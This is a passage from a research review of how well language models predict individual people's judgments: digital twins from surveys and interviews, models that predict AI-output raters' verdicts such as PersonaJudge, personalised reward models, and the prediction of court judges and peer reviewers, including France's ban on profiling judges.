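The main reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey mostly asks about facts and long-held opinions, and the record often contains something close to the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that about 55% of the answers the model has to predict are stated or implied in the person's other survey answers, a larger share than in the interviews. The new Columbia questions often asked people to react to an article, a job advertisement or a product they had never seen.

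The games in Park and colleagues' study support this explanation. None of the interviews stated how the person would play, and a model reading them found some basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. Personal data didn't make predictions of the games more accurate, much as Peng and colleagues found for new questions.

The correlations aren't comparable either, since the 0.86 for personality measures correlation across one person's scores, while the Columbia figure of 0.197 measures it across people. Measured across people, Park and colleagues' predictions had correlations of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.11 in the games, and the Columbia result falls between them. The results still differ, but more by type of question than by research team.

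Differences in baselines widen the apparent gap further. Normalised accuracy of 88% is less impressive given that demographics alone reach 77% in one study and random guessing reaches 72% in the other. The demographic baselines also differed in strength. Park and colleagues' demographic prompt contained age, sex, race, party and ideology, whereas the Columbia version had 14 facts, including religion, income, education and employment, so a record had less to add.

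The choice of model probably explains little. In one study, personal data helped GPT-4o and Opus 5.5 almost equally, and in the other, using newer models didn't fix the digital twins' poor performance.

There is also a yardstick on which the two sides agree. Both teams trained conventional prediction programs on other participants' answers to the same question, something a digital twin doesn't need. In the Columbia study, the twins' cross-person correlation matched that of a program trained on about 180 people. In Park and colleagues' study, a program trained on 200 people was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the model with either interviews or survey answers. In both cases, then, a twin was worth roughly as much as asking 200 other people the question first. (For accuracy instead of correlation, the Columbia figure was lower, at about 75 people.)

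These results give supporters of digital twins a good case. A model that has never seen anyone's answer to a question can do as well as a program trained on a couple of hundred answers to it. On stable attitudes, the model closes most of the gap between the accuracy of a demographic guess and how consistently people repeat their own answers. It also does more than look up answers, since interview-based predictions were still 5 points more accurate than demographic ones on survey questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor clearly implied.

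Sceptics can reply that twins are weakest when nobody has asked the person anything similar, which is when a prediction is most valuable. They can also point to results from other kinds of data. Di Cursi and colleagues, who predicted personality from Facebook posts, found that models often made similar predictions for everyone, with GPT-4 a partial exception. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 benchmark, Psych-201, on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

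A long personal record should be a real help in filling in someone's missing survey answers. But predicting a judge's verdict on two AI answers the judge has never read seems more like predicting an answer to one of the new Columbia questions, where the sceptics have the better evidence.

### Predicting how a person would change their mind

A judge can also change their verdict when the facts change, so a useful model would have to predict how that person responds to new information. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this ability directly in *HugAgent*. More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept the 54 whose data passed their quality checks. Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then explained their views to a chatbot, in 8 to 20 exchanges per interview. The topics were healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules about what people may build where).

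The first task was to predict a person's current view. For instance, after reading what someone had said about trust and safety, a model had to predict whether the person thought more reliable technology would raise or lower support for surveillance cameras. The second task was to predict the person's opinion if the situation changed, such as if the cameras' footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. The model had to predict the new opinion on a 10-point scale, and how much various reasons, such as privacy, would matter on a 5-point scale. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale.

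| Predictor | Current views | Views in a changed situation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so how far a model falls below the bottom row is more informative than its raw percentage. The best models were 7 points below people's own consistency on current views and 17 points below it on changed situations. The human figures come from only 13 people and could easily be off by 5 points, but that is too little to close the 17-point gap. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old.

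The models tended to predict that people would keep their existing views, and most of the errors were missed changes of opinion. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, but it predicted the direction of the change correctly 89% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested what kind of knowledge the models were using by giving GPT-4o different information about each person and comparing its accuracy.

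| Information given to GPT-4o | Current views | Views in a changed situation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Same person, different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Same person, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

Giving the model a person's interview on one topic didn't help it predict their current views on another, and helped only slightly in predicting how those views would change. Another person's interview on the right topic didn't help either, with 39.3% accuracy on changed situations. The model needed an interview with the right person on the right topic. Li and colleagues conclude that models match the question to related remarks in the interview and don't form a general picture of how the person reasons. If that is right, learning how a judge rates medical answers may do very little to help a model predict how the same judge would rate legal ones.

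These gains are also smaller when measured against predicting the most common answer, which did better than GPT-4o with demographics alone. With the full interview, GPT-4o beat that baseline by 9 points for current views and 5 for changed situations.

### When more personal data stops helping

A little relevant information provides most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, survey accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic information. Bullet-point summaries of the full interviews scored 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it.

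Additional interview text stopped helping even sooner when models made predictions about changed situations. Li and colleagues gave models between five exchanges and the entire interview. With the full interview, accuracy on current views rose by about 5 points, though this could be chance with so few participants. Accuracy on changed situations changed by less than a point. In 43% of cases, each covering one person and one topic, the length made no difference. When it did, a shorter extract usually worked best. Longer interviews sometimes made a model more confident in wrong predictions.

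Cutting the record down can still lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues used a search step to pick the five most relevant exchanges and discarded the rest, accuracy on changed situations was 51.9%, compared with 60.0% when they added the same five exchanges to the full interview. Removing or moving the most informative exchanges also reduced accuracy more than replacing later, less informative ones with unrelated text. A short record works only if it contains the most informative exchanges, and a search for passages that resemble the question may not find them.

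The evidence on summarising survey answers is mixed. Toubia and colleagues lost almost 4 points when they replaced the full record with a summary, but Peng and colleagues lost very little with a summary a tenth as long as the full record. Their summary turned answers into statements and scores and showed how the person ranked against others, for example on extraversion. A model may find a percentile easier to use than dozens of separate answers, but the two studies also tested different questions, so the ranking may not explain the different results.

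Several 2026 studies examine whether organising a person's survey answers better can improve predictions from the same answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts each person's record into three profiles: who the person is and what they know, how they approach choices, and what they value. It compares these profiles with the raw record for 100 people from the Columbia dataset. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that richer histories tend to make personas more faithful, but that earlier work has not established which parts of a history help.

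Another approach is to build a different profile for each task. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which earlier answers matter for a task and writes explicit rules for when those answers should raise or lower a prediction. Its rules for buying decisions carried over to people and products that the system had not seen while learning them. The paper does not claim that the rules carry over any further, and a profile built to predict purchases may not help predict answers about politics.

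Other people's answers can improve a model's predictions even when it can gain little more from a person's own record. Park and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, participants' interviews and survey answers, and it predicted 69.0% of survey answers correctly. After they fine-tuned it on other participants' records and answers to the same questions, its accuracy rose to 75.2%, above the 72.8% that Opus 5.5 reached with the same information about each person. When they fine-tuned it with demographics instead of full records, it reached only 62.2%. To reach the higher accuracy, the model needed both details about the person and examples of how such details relate to the answer.

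Even when Peng and colleagues trained their conventional program on the full records and new answers of up to 650 people, its cross-person correlation on new questions stayed below 0.29. The record itself is therefore probably part of what limits the twins. Five hundred answers about personality, reasoning and money may not contain much information about how someone will react to a particular news article, and if so, arranging them differently would not help.

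## How well do models predict one rater's verdicts?

Showing a model how a rater judged earlier pairs of AI answers helps it predict the rater's next verdict, but usually by only a few percentage points. The most detailed evidence comes from PersonaJudge, a method that He and colleagues published in July 2026. PersonaJudge has one advantage over the digital twins that had to answer new questions, because its information about the rater consists of verdicts on the same kind of material.

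### How PersonaJudge works

Thirty-two professional annotators judged conversations from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation came with two possible replies. Raters chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, and could answer "neutral" in either. Each task had 21 raters, ten of whom did both tasks. Each rater gave 100 verdicts per task, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks. Each conversation received verdicts from three raters.

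The raters then watched replays of their screen activity and explained aloud how they had reached each verdict. This gave He and colleagues the spoken reasoning and a log of clicks, scrolling and mouse movements as extra data.

The model first predicts whether the rater had any preference and, if so, then predicts which reply the rater preferred. The prompt includes one, two, four or eight of the rater's earlier verdicts as examples, drawn from 40 that the researchers set aside. The rater's other 60 verdicts serve as the test. As far as possible, half of the examples in the first step are neutral verdicts, and the examples in the second step are split evenly between verdicts favouring one reply and verdicts favouring the other.

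He and colleagues tested 64 settings, combining four models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of example: verdicts alone, verdicts with reasoning, verdicts with screen activity, and verdicts with both. They compared each setting with an unpersonalised judge, which was the same model following the same two steps without any examples.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
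| Uniform guess | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Unpersonalised judge | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| PersonaJudge, recommended setting | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Rater's own most frequent label | 0.499 | 0.468 |

The recommended setting is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasoning. It beat the unpersonalised version of the same model by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. But it was among the best of 64 settings on the same items used to measure this lead, so part of the lead is probably luck. When He and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only three settings significantly beat their unpersonalised judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

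Spoken reasoning was the most useful addition. With verdicts alone, average accuracy was 0.489 on harmlessness and 0.501 on helpfulness. Reasoning raised these figures to 0.505 and 0.537, though only the gain on helpfulness was statistically significant. Screen activity lowered them to 0.457 and 0.492. He and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because it puts a rater's criteria into words, which a language model can apply to a new pair. If Ruth says she marks down long answers to simple questions, the model has a rule to follow. Mouse positions and timestamps are much less directly connected to her tastes and may distract the model. A summary of the log, such as how long she spent on each reply, might work better than the raw events the study used.

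Raters took four and a half to five minutes to explain a verdict, enough time to judge about five more pairs. But more verdicts might not have helped either, since accuracy hardly rose between four examples and eight. Raters also gave their explanations after reaching their verdicts, so the explanations may partly be rationalisations.

All four models are more than a year and a half old. The choice among them made little difference, so the study gives no strong reason to expect a newer model to do much better.

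### How much of the prediction is personal?

The best evidence that PersonaJudge learns something about the individual comes from swapping in another rater's examples. On the 84% of verdicts for which this comparison was possible, accuracy was 0.477 on harmlessness and 0.515 on helpfulness with the right rater's examples, compared with 0.450 and 0.471 with someone else's. The right examples worked better for 15 of the 21 raters on harmlessness and 20 of the 21 on helpfulness. He and colleagues add that this advantage grows with the number of examples, as it should if the personalisation is real. Their figures show this for harmlessness, where the advantage rises from nothing with one example to about four points with eight, but on helpfulness it is about four points throughout.

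A gain of three or four points is real but small, and the average setting did not significantly beat a program that always guesses the rater's most frequent label. This comparison is slightly unfair to the method because the average includes the settings with screen activity. The recommended setting scored 8 points above that program on harmlessness and 9 on helpfulness, although luck in picking it inflates these leads too. The balanced examples may also have lowered the method's scores. If half of the examples in the first step are neutral for every rater, the model can't learn from them that Ruth says "neutral" 60 times out of 100.

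The examples seem to teach the model that "neutral" is an acceptable answer. The raters chose it for 43.9% of harmlessness pairs and 31.1% of helpfulness pairs. The unpersonalised judges chose it for at most 4%, and the models given examples chose it for between 10% and 20%. On harmlessness, the average gain in accuracy came entirely from two raters. The unpersonalised judges had predicted only 12% and 21% of these raters' verdicts, presumably because both usually chose neutral, and examples raised this to 53% and 45%. For the other 19 raters, the average change was close to zero.

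He and colleagues treat verdicts that differ from the consensus label as the decisive test. These made up 20.2% of verdicts on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness, excluding pairs on which all three raters differed. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of them correctly. He and colleagues say this accuracy can't be reached using information about the group, but it is only about three percentage points better than a uniform guess.

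An appendix to the paper reports two further measures, one of which is whether the model departs from the consensus when the rater does. On harmlessness, the published figures imply that the model departed from the consensus on about 59% of the verdicts where the rater dissented and 48% of those where the rater agreed with the majority. On helpfulness, the figures were 57% and 42%. He and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model picks up individual dissent, but it could also come from the items, because every dissenting verdict concerns a pair that split the raters, while many of the agreeing verdicts concern pairs on which they were unanimous. A model given no information about Ruth would probably also miss the majority's verdict more often on pairs that split the raters.

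The other measure is direction, or how often the rater and the model chose the same label when both departed from the consensus. They did so 62% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness, against 50% expected by chance. This measure has the same weakness. If the majority was neutral and Ruth preferred the first reply, a model might choose the first reply simply because it was slightly better. Scoring the unpersonalised judge, or the version with another rater's examples, on the same items would show how much of the agreement is specific to the rater, but the appendix includes neither comparison.

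We can also test how well a colleague's verdict predicts Ruth's. Each two-to-one split has one dissent among three verdicts, so if 20.2% of verdicts are dissents, 60.6% of pairs are split and 39.4% are unanimous. If we predict Ruth's verdict by copying Samir's, we will be right on all the unanimous pairs and a third of the split ones, or 59.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 53.4% for helpfulness. On these pairs, PersonaJudge's average setting scored 49.0% and 52.7%. Leaving out the pairs on which all three raters differed makes the colleague's scores somewhat too high. So where a second person has already judged the pair, their verdict is at least as good a guide to Ruth's as the average PersonaJudge prediction.

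### Which raters are hard to predict?

Averaged over all settings, accuracy ranged from 0.375 for the least predictable rater to 0.565 for the most predictable on harmlessness, and from 0.386 to 0.655 on helpfulness. Raters who often chose neutral were much harder to predict on helpfulness, where the correlation between a rater's share of neutral verdicts and the model's accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness. The models correctly predicted only 36% of neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness, and usually predicted a preference for the rest. They less often predicted a preference for one reply when the rater had preferred the other.

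He and colleagues compared each rater with the majority of the other raters and found that those who disagreed more were also harder to predict, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. This is a problem for personalised prediction, because predicting the consensus would work nearly as well for people who agree with the majority.

Among the ten raters who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). How predictable a rater was on one task was only weakly related to how predictable they were on the other (0.18). Both figures are rough with only ten people, but they suggest that a model that predicts a rater's helpfulness verdicts well won't necessarily predict the same rater's harmlessness verdicts well.

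Some of this difficulty may come from raters being inconsistent. Someone who finds two replies about equally good may say "neutral" one day and choose the first reply the next. Without a retest, the study can't distinguish such unstable verdicts from stable but unusual tastes.

### Short personas, and models that can express doubt

Two years earlier, Dong and colleagues had found that short personas were a weak basis for prediction. They gave models a description of a person and two options, and asked which option the person had chosen. GPT-4, the best model overall, averaged 72.5% accuracy across four datasets, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 94.6% on one of the datasets, a set of Reddit posts in which one option openly reflected the persona and the other didn't. Without that set, its average was 65.1%.

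The dataset closest to the necklace example is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and gave feedback on their replies. GPT-4 scored about 73% on it, whether it was given each person's full persona or only their religion. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two replies was often so much better that the persona hardly mattered. On survey questions about social and political opinions, accuracy rose from 59% with religion alone to 63% with the full persona.

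Dong and colleagues then asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. On the survey questions, GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80 for 16% of its predictions, and 80% of these were right, compared with 60% of the rest. On PRISM, 12% of its predictions were confident, and about 90% of those were right. An overseer could therefore act on the confident predictions and leave the others to the person. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was no more accurate on the survey questions when it gave a high certainty.

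GPT-4's confidence didn't mean the same thing on both datasets. Given only a person's religion, it was confident about just 0.3% of the survey questions, which was appropriate. On PRISM it was still confident about 9% of the pairs of replies, and it was right on 88% of those. Its confidence there seems to have depended mostly on how obvious the better reply was, so it is little evidence that GPT-4 understood the person.

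Three crowd workers read the same personas and guessed the answer to each of 300 survey questions. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. When they were confident, they were right 71% of the time and GPT-4 79%, but each figure rests on fewer than 50 questions. The similar overall scores suggest that the information in the personas limited accuracy more than the reader's ability did.

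Models also seldom declared a tie when given the option. When Dong and colleagues offered GPT-4 that option on a dataset of people's reactions to distressing news articles, its accuracy fell from 59% to 42%. The unpersonalised judges in the PersonaJudge study likewise seldom chose "neutral". Asking a model for a preference and a certainty score seems to work better than offering it a middle option.

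### Personalised reward models

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. A personalised one also takes information about the user u, so the probability that this user prefers answer A to answer B becomes

P(A over B | u) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, u) − r(B, u))).

The same two answers can now rank in opposite orders for Ruth and Samir. Some systems produce the scores directly, while *P-GenRM* (2026) first has the model write an evaluation for the particular user, which makes scoring slower, according to the paper.

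*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduces one of several tests for such models, built from the recorded preferences of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM. The test keeps the data best suited to personalisation and removes PRISM pairs that a user scored less than 10% apart. This filtering makes sense for training, but it removes many of the near-ties that PersonaJudge handled worst. Scores on such a test therefore probably overstate how well a model would predict all of a rater's verdicts.

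On another test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. Models given no user profile also beat chance, so part of that score probably comes from knowing which answers people generally like. The paper reports that larger models were not reliably better at predicting a user's preferences and concludes that models need special training to do it.

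*PersRM-R1* (2025) found the opposite, that larger models were consistently more accurate. Its own relatively small model scored 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, CCAT and CMCC. These are by far the highest figures in this area, but they may measure a different ability. The test sets share their names with collections of writing by known authors, so the task may be closer to recognising someone's style than to predicting their verdict on two answers.

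*PRISM-X* (2026) includes a comparison with human consistency, which the PersonaJudge study lacks. It ran matched experiments with real people and with models simulating them. The simulated users roughly reproduced people's overall ranking of the chatbots, but they matched people's individual judgments much less closely than people matched their own. They were also far more alike than the real users, and the order of the replies influenced them more strongly. A company that only wants to know which of its models people like best might get a usable answer from such simulations, but it shouldn't rely on them to predict what one user thinks of one reply.

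### Predicting who disagrees, and how much

Researchers in language technology have been predicting individual raters for longer, mostly on questions such as whether a comment is sarcastic. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, teams had to predict the label each rater gave. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on four datasets. Lower scores are better, and the baseline always predicts the most frequent label in the training data.

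| Task | Raters | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is this reply? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Only the winning team significantly beat the baseline on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters made the task hard, but the sarcasm dataset had even more raters and a much larger improvement. The type of answer may matter more. Sarcasm raters used a scale from 1 to 6, from which a model can quickly learn that one person scores high and another low. A yes/no label gives less information about such habits.

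The two datasets with only four raters gave the best results, partly because each rater had labelled hundreds of items. The leading systems there also used the raters' written explanations. If a system saw the explanation for the item it was predicting, that would have revealed much of the answer, so these two scores deserve some caution. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so none of the results show how well a system would predict a new rater's verdicts.

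The winning system fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and filled the prompt with as many of the rater's past labels as would fit. Past labels produced large gains, while age, gender and other demographics added almost nothing. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' weak results from personas. One team with a smaller model benefited from including raters' nationality and ethnicity, so demographics may still help when a system can't make good use of examples.

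A more modest aim is to predict how a group of raters will split, without predicting who will be on which side. LLM judges are poor at this too, at least without special training. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) used up to 14 tests to compare the probabilities that four small open models gave to each rating with how often people chose it. They measured the gap by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap. The average distance for one of the models was 0.565.

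For scale, two of the three raters in the necklace example preferred the short answer. A judge certain that everyone would prefer the short answer would be 0.36 away from their verdicts, and one certain that everyone would prefer the long answer would be 0.56 away. So, on average, the untrained model was about as far off as a judge certain that everyone shared the minority's view.

Lyu and colleagues left the model unchanged and used individual ratings, instead of averages, to train a small correction to its internal calculations. The distance fell to 0.352, and fine-tuning the model lowered it to 0.338. The correction also improved predictions of the average rating, raising the correlation from 0.449 to 0.579, although they had not trained it for that. But a correction learned on one test transferred poorly to others, so a developer would need new human ratings for each kind of judgment.

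Much of the problem comes from how developers train these judges. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that training on single labels imposes one right answer on questions that may not have one. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses the same problem by training judges to match the whole spread of human ratings. Models also use rating scales differently from people. In an example from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), LLM judges mostly gave translations very positive ratings, unlike the human raters.

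LLM judges sometimes fail to predict even the consensus among human raters. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (*LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets and found that agreement with people varied widely. On one set of safety ratings, GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of −0.24, which is worse than chance. A single human rater reached only 0.27 against the pooled verdict on the same data, so there was little consensus to predict.

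A small panel can also get the consensus wrong. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study that collected 100 labels per item for items chosen from two existing datasets. The new majority differed from the original one on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. The consensus labels in the PersonaJudge study came from three raters, so some raters counted as dissenters might have been in the majority on a larger panel.

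Even a model that predicts individual labels well may not capture what is distinctive about a rater. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to produce both the label and the explanation that a particular rater would give. A second model tried to match each output to one of four raters. On the dataset about whether one statement follows from another, which the 2025 competition also used, the second model did only moderately better than chance, even on outputs from the best fine-tuned systems. The four raters often cited the same evidence in their explanations, which made them hard to tell apart.

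## How well do models predict court judges, peer reviewers and patients?

Court judges leave much fuller records than raters, who pick one of two replies in under a minute. A judge may publish hundreds of decisions, each reached slowly and with written reasons. Telling a model which judge is deciding improves its predictions, but in most tests the facts of the case account for most of the accuracy. Peer reviewers and patients are harder to study because researchers rarely have both a record of the person and a later decision to check predictions against.

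### Writing like a judge

Court decisions are hard to train on because they mix reasoning with procedure and background facts. To build JudgeMeNot, a method for imitating Israeli judges, Razumenko and colleagues used language models to pick out individual pieces of reasoning and write a question that each one would answer. This gave them about 62,000 questions and answers. For each judge, they then trained a separate add-on to a small model, Gemma 3, first on the judge's raw decisions and then on the questions and answers.

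Razumenko and colleagues compared this two-stage training with other ways of personalising a model on three tasks, including answering such questions. It came closest to the judges' own wording, style and meaning. They also tested whether a program could tell the models' text from the judges' real text. The program was right 70.3% of the time when the model had no personal training and 49.8% of the time after both stages, which is no better than chance. Judges have recognisable styles, since a program could tell two real judges apart 84.3% of the time.

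The test is easier to pass than it sounds. The program also did no better than guessing (49.6%) against a version trained only on the questions and answers, even though that version's text resembled the judges' own less closely.

None of these results show whether the model reaches the judge's verdict. "The appeal is allowed, for the reasons above" and "The appeal is dismissed, for the reasons above" differ by one word, so a measure of how similar the wording is would score them as nearly identical.

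### Votes on the US Supreme Court

Researchers were predicting Supreme Court decisions long before language models existed. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports that always predicting a win for the party bringing the appeal is right nearly 68% of the time. This baseline is high because the Court mostly takes cases in which it sees some reason to overturn the lower court. In the paper's survey of earlier work, a 2004 model was 75% accurate on 696 cases and a 2017 model was 70% accurate on about 28,000. A crowd of people playing a prediction game reached 81%. The statistical models therefore beat the baseline by only a few points, and most of this work predicted the Court's decision rather than each justice's vote.

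One program did predict individual votes, and got 83% right. According to *DRAssist* (2025), it ignored the content of the case and used the other eight justices' votes in that case, along with all nine justices' past votes. This reveals a lot about how justices vote together, but a lawyer preparing for a hearing doesn't have the other eight votes.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten recent language models predict individual justices' answers, without naming the justices. Each model first read a justice's past opinions and coded them on 14 questions, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose. The averages formed the justice's profile. The model then received the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes/no legal question, and predicted the justice's answer.

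The test used 110 cases that had split the Court. Each case appeared twice, once with the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once with that of the justice who wrote the dissent. Because the two justices gave opposite answers, a model given no profile is right about exactly one of them.

| Predictor | Majority author | Dissenter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 91% | 9% | 50% |
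| With profile, average of ten models | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| With profile, best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 89% | 53% | 71% |

The top row shows how serious leakage can be. Without any information about the justice, the models gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the ruling. An ordinary test would have counted this as excellent prediction, but recall gives no overall advantage here because a recalled ruling is right for the majority author and wrong for the dissenter.

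The 12-point average gain over 50% therefore comes from the profiles. This gain is larger than most personal data produced in predictions of raters. However, the average model still mispredicted more than half of dissenters' verdicts, and the weakest model barely beat 50% overall. The 71% can't be compared with the 68% baseline above, because half of the verdicts in this test are dissents.

It is less clear how personal the profiles are. One of the 14 questions is whether the justice leans conservative or liberal. In one version of the test, removing this question reduced the average gain only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But liberal and conservative justices probably also differ on several of the other questions, such as those about equality and government power. A model given only each justice's camp might do nearly as well on cases that divided the camps. A model might also identify a justice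 from the profile, and Zheng and colleagues accept that knowledge from training may have contributed.

### Tribunals and family courts

Lower courts have many more judges and less famous cases, but some studies of them don't look at individual judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences models gave in two fictional cases with the average sentence given by 123 retired judges, which is a consensus label.

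*Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) uses 13,937 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Its models predicted whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or had some other outcome. The paper scores predictions by macro-F1, which combines how often predictions of an outcome are correct with the share of actual cases of that outcome the model finds. Rare outcomes count as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 100.

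Sójka and colleagues raised a fine-tuned language model's score from 57.2 to 60.1 by adding the judge's identity to the prompt. The gain was only 0.6 points when they weighted each outcome by how common it was. Their best system scored 65.2. It learned a set of numbers to represent each judge and adjusted how much weight to give those numbers for each outcome. It also used more detailed outcome labels and a different structure, so the judge's identity doesn't account for the whole improvement. Including the judge in a smaller model of the same design added 3.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

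Even those three points may not reflect how judges think. When Sójka and colleagues grouped the judges by what the system had learned about them, some groups stood out for default judgments, which tribunals often issue when an employer doesn't respond, and others for full decisions on the merits. If tribunals assign different kinds of cases to different judges, the model can infer something about the case as well as the judge from the judge's identity.

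Zambrano tested whether a program trained on one judge's past rulings predicts that judge better than a program trained on other judges' rulings. The data were 18,937 French appeal rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. A language model extracted facts from each case, such as what each parent had asked for, and conventional programs made the predictions. Thirteen judges had enough rulings to train a separate program for each.

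The paper's headline comparison is between the best judge-specific program, with a macro-F1 of 92.85, and the best general one, with 82.63. These scores come from different sets of cases, and the higher one is the best of many and was measured on only 63 rulings. Testing both programs on the same judge's rulings is fairer, and averaging Zambrano's figures over the 13 judges gives a smaller difference.

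| Type of program | Trained on this judge | Trained on other judges | Judges better predicted by their own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.7 | 78.8 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classifier | 83.3 | 77.5 | 9 of 13 |

A gain of three to six points is respectable given that the general program had far more training data, but part of it could be due to leakage between the training and test data. French courts rule on each child separately, and the average case in the dataset has nearly two rulings. The test sets contain almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child rather than by family. If so, a judge's own program may have trained on one sibling's ruling and been tested on another's, an advantage the general program didn't have. Local practice may also explain part of the gain, since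 most of the judges sat in a single court.

The parents' requests and the child's wishes were the most useful facts for all the programs. Without them, the programs' scores for some judges fell by around 30 points, far more than any program gained from information about the judge.

Researchers usually have to take the facts of a case from the final judgment, because the original filings aren't available in bulk. A judge who has already decided may describe the facts in a way that supports the decision. Zambrano gives an extreme example from France's highest civil and criminal court, which introduces the losing and winning sides' arguments with different stock phrases. Models have scored above 96% on its decisions, but they could have done so by detecting these phrases. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tests whether predictions for UK Employment Tribunal cases remain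 accurate once such cues are removed. Sójka and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may partly depend on such cues.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Zambrano's 13 judges have invented names, such as Anatole and Orillon, because French law required it. Since March 2019 it has been a crime to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

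The same reform made court decisions freely available online. People may therefore study the decisions and compare judges under pseudonyms, as long as they don't link any patterns they find to identifiable judges. A model built to predict how a named French judge will rule would almost certainly be illegal, since the law explicitly lists prediction among the prohibited uses.

The main argument for the ban is that it limits forum-shopping, in which litigants try to get their case before a favourable court. *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives this as the law's aim. Judges also had a more immediate concern, and asked for protection after public data suggested that some of them routinely rejected asylum claims, according to *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"* in Legal Futures. A judge who expects every ruling to feed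 into a public profile might start ruling with the profile in mind, which would harm judicial independence.

Critics answer that the asylum figures are a reason to allow such research, because the public has a strong interest in knowing if a refugee's chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) also objects that the law covers traditional legal scholarship on individual judges as well as large-scale data analysis. Zheng and colleagues describe reading a judge's past opinions before a hearing as common practice among lawyers. A ban on systematic profiles leaves that informal knowledge to clients who can afford experienced lawyers.

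Sójka and colleagues, who work under English law, defend analysing judges to check whether similar cases get similar treatment, but consider profiling them for litigation strategy ethically problematic. Restricting how the analysis is used seems better than banning it, but would be hard to enforce because the same model can serve both purposes.

### Peer reviewers

Peer review seems like a good source of individual verdicts because reviewers score scientific papers and explain their scores. But the easiest outcome to collect is whether a journal or conference accepted the paper. An editor or committee decides that after reading several reviews, and a model could predict the decision without knowing anything about any reviewer.

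Similarly, a model can predict the average score correctly without predicting each reviewer's score. If three reviewers give a paper 3, 6 and 9 out of 10, a model that predicts 6 matches the average but is three points off for two of them.

To predict one reviewer, a model needs that person's earlier reviews, but conferences that publish reviews usually hide who wrote them. Organisers could solve this by giving each reviewer a permanent pseudonym, much as Zambrano did for judges. The model would then have to beat the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same paper, which already reflects the paper's quality. Evans and colleagues also pointed out that the records don't show how much work went into each review.

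### What an incapacitated patient would choose

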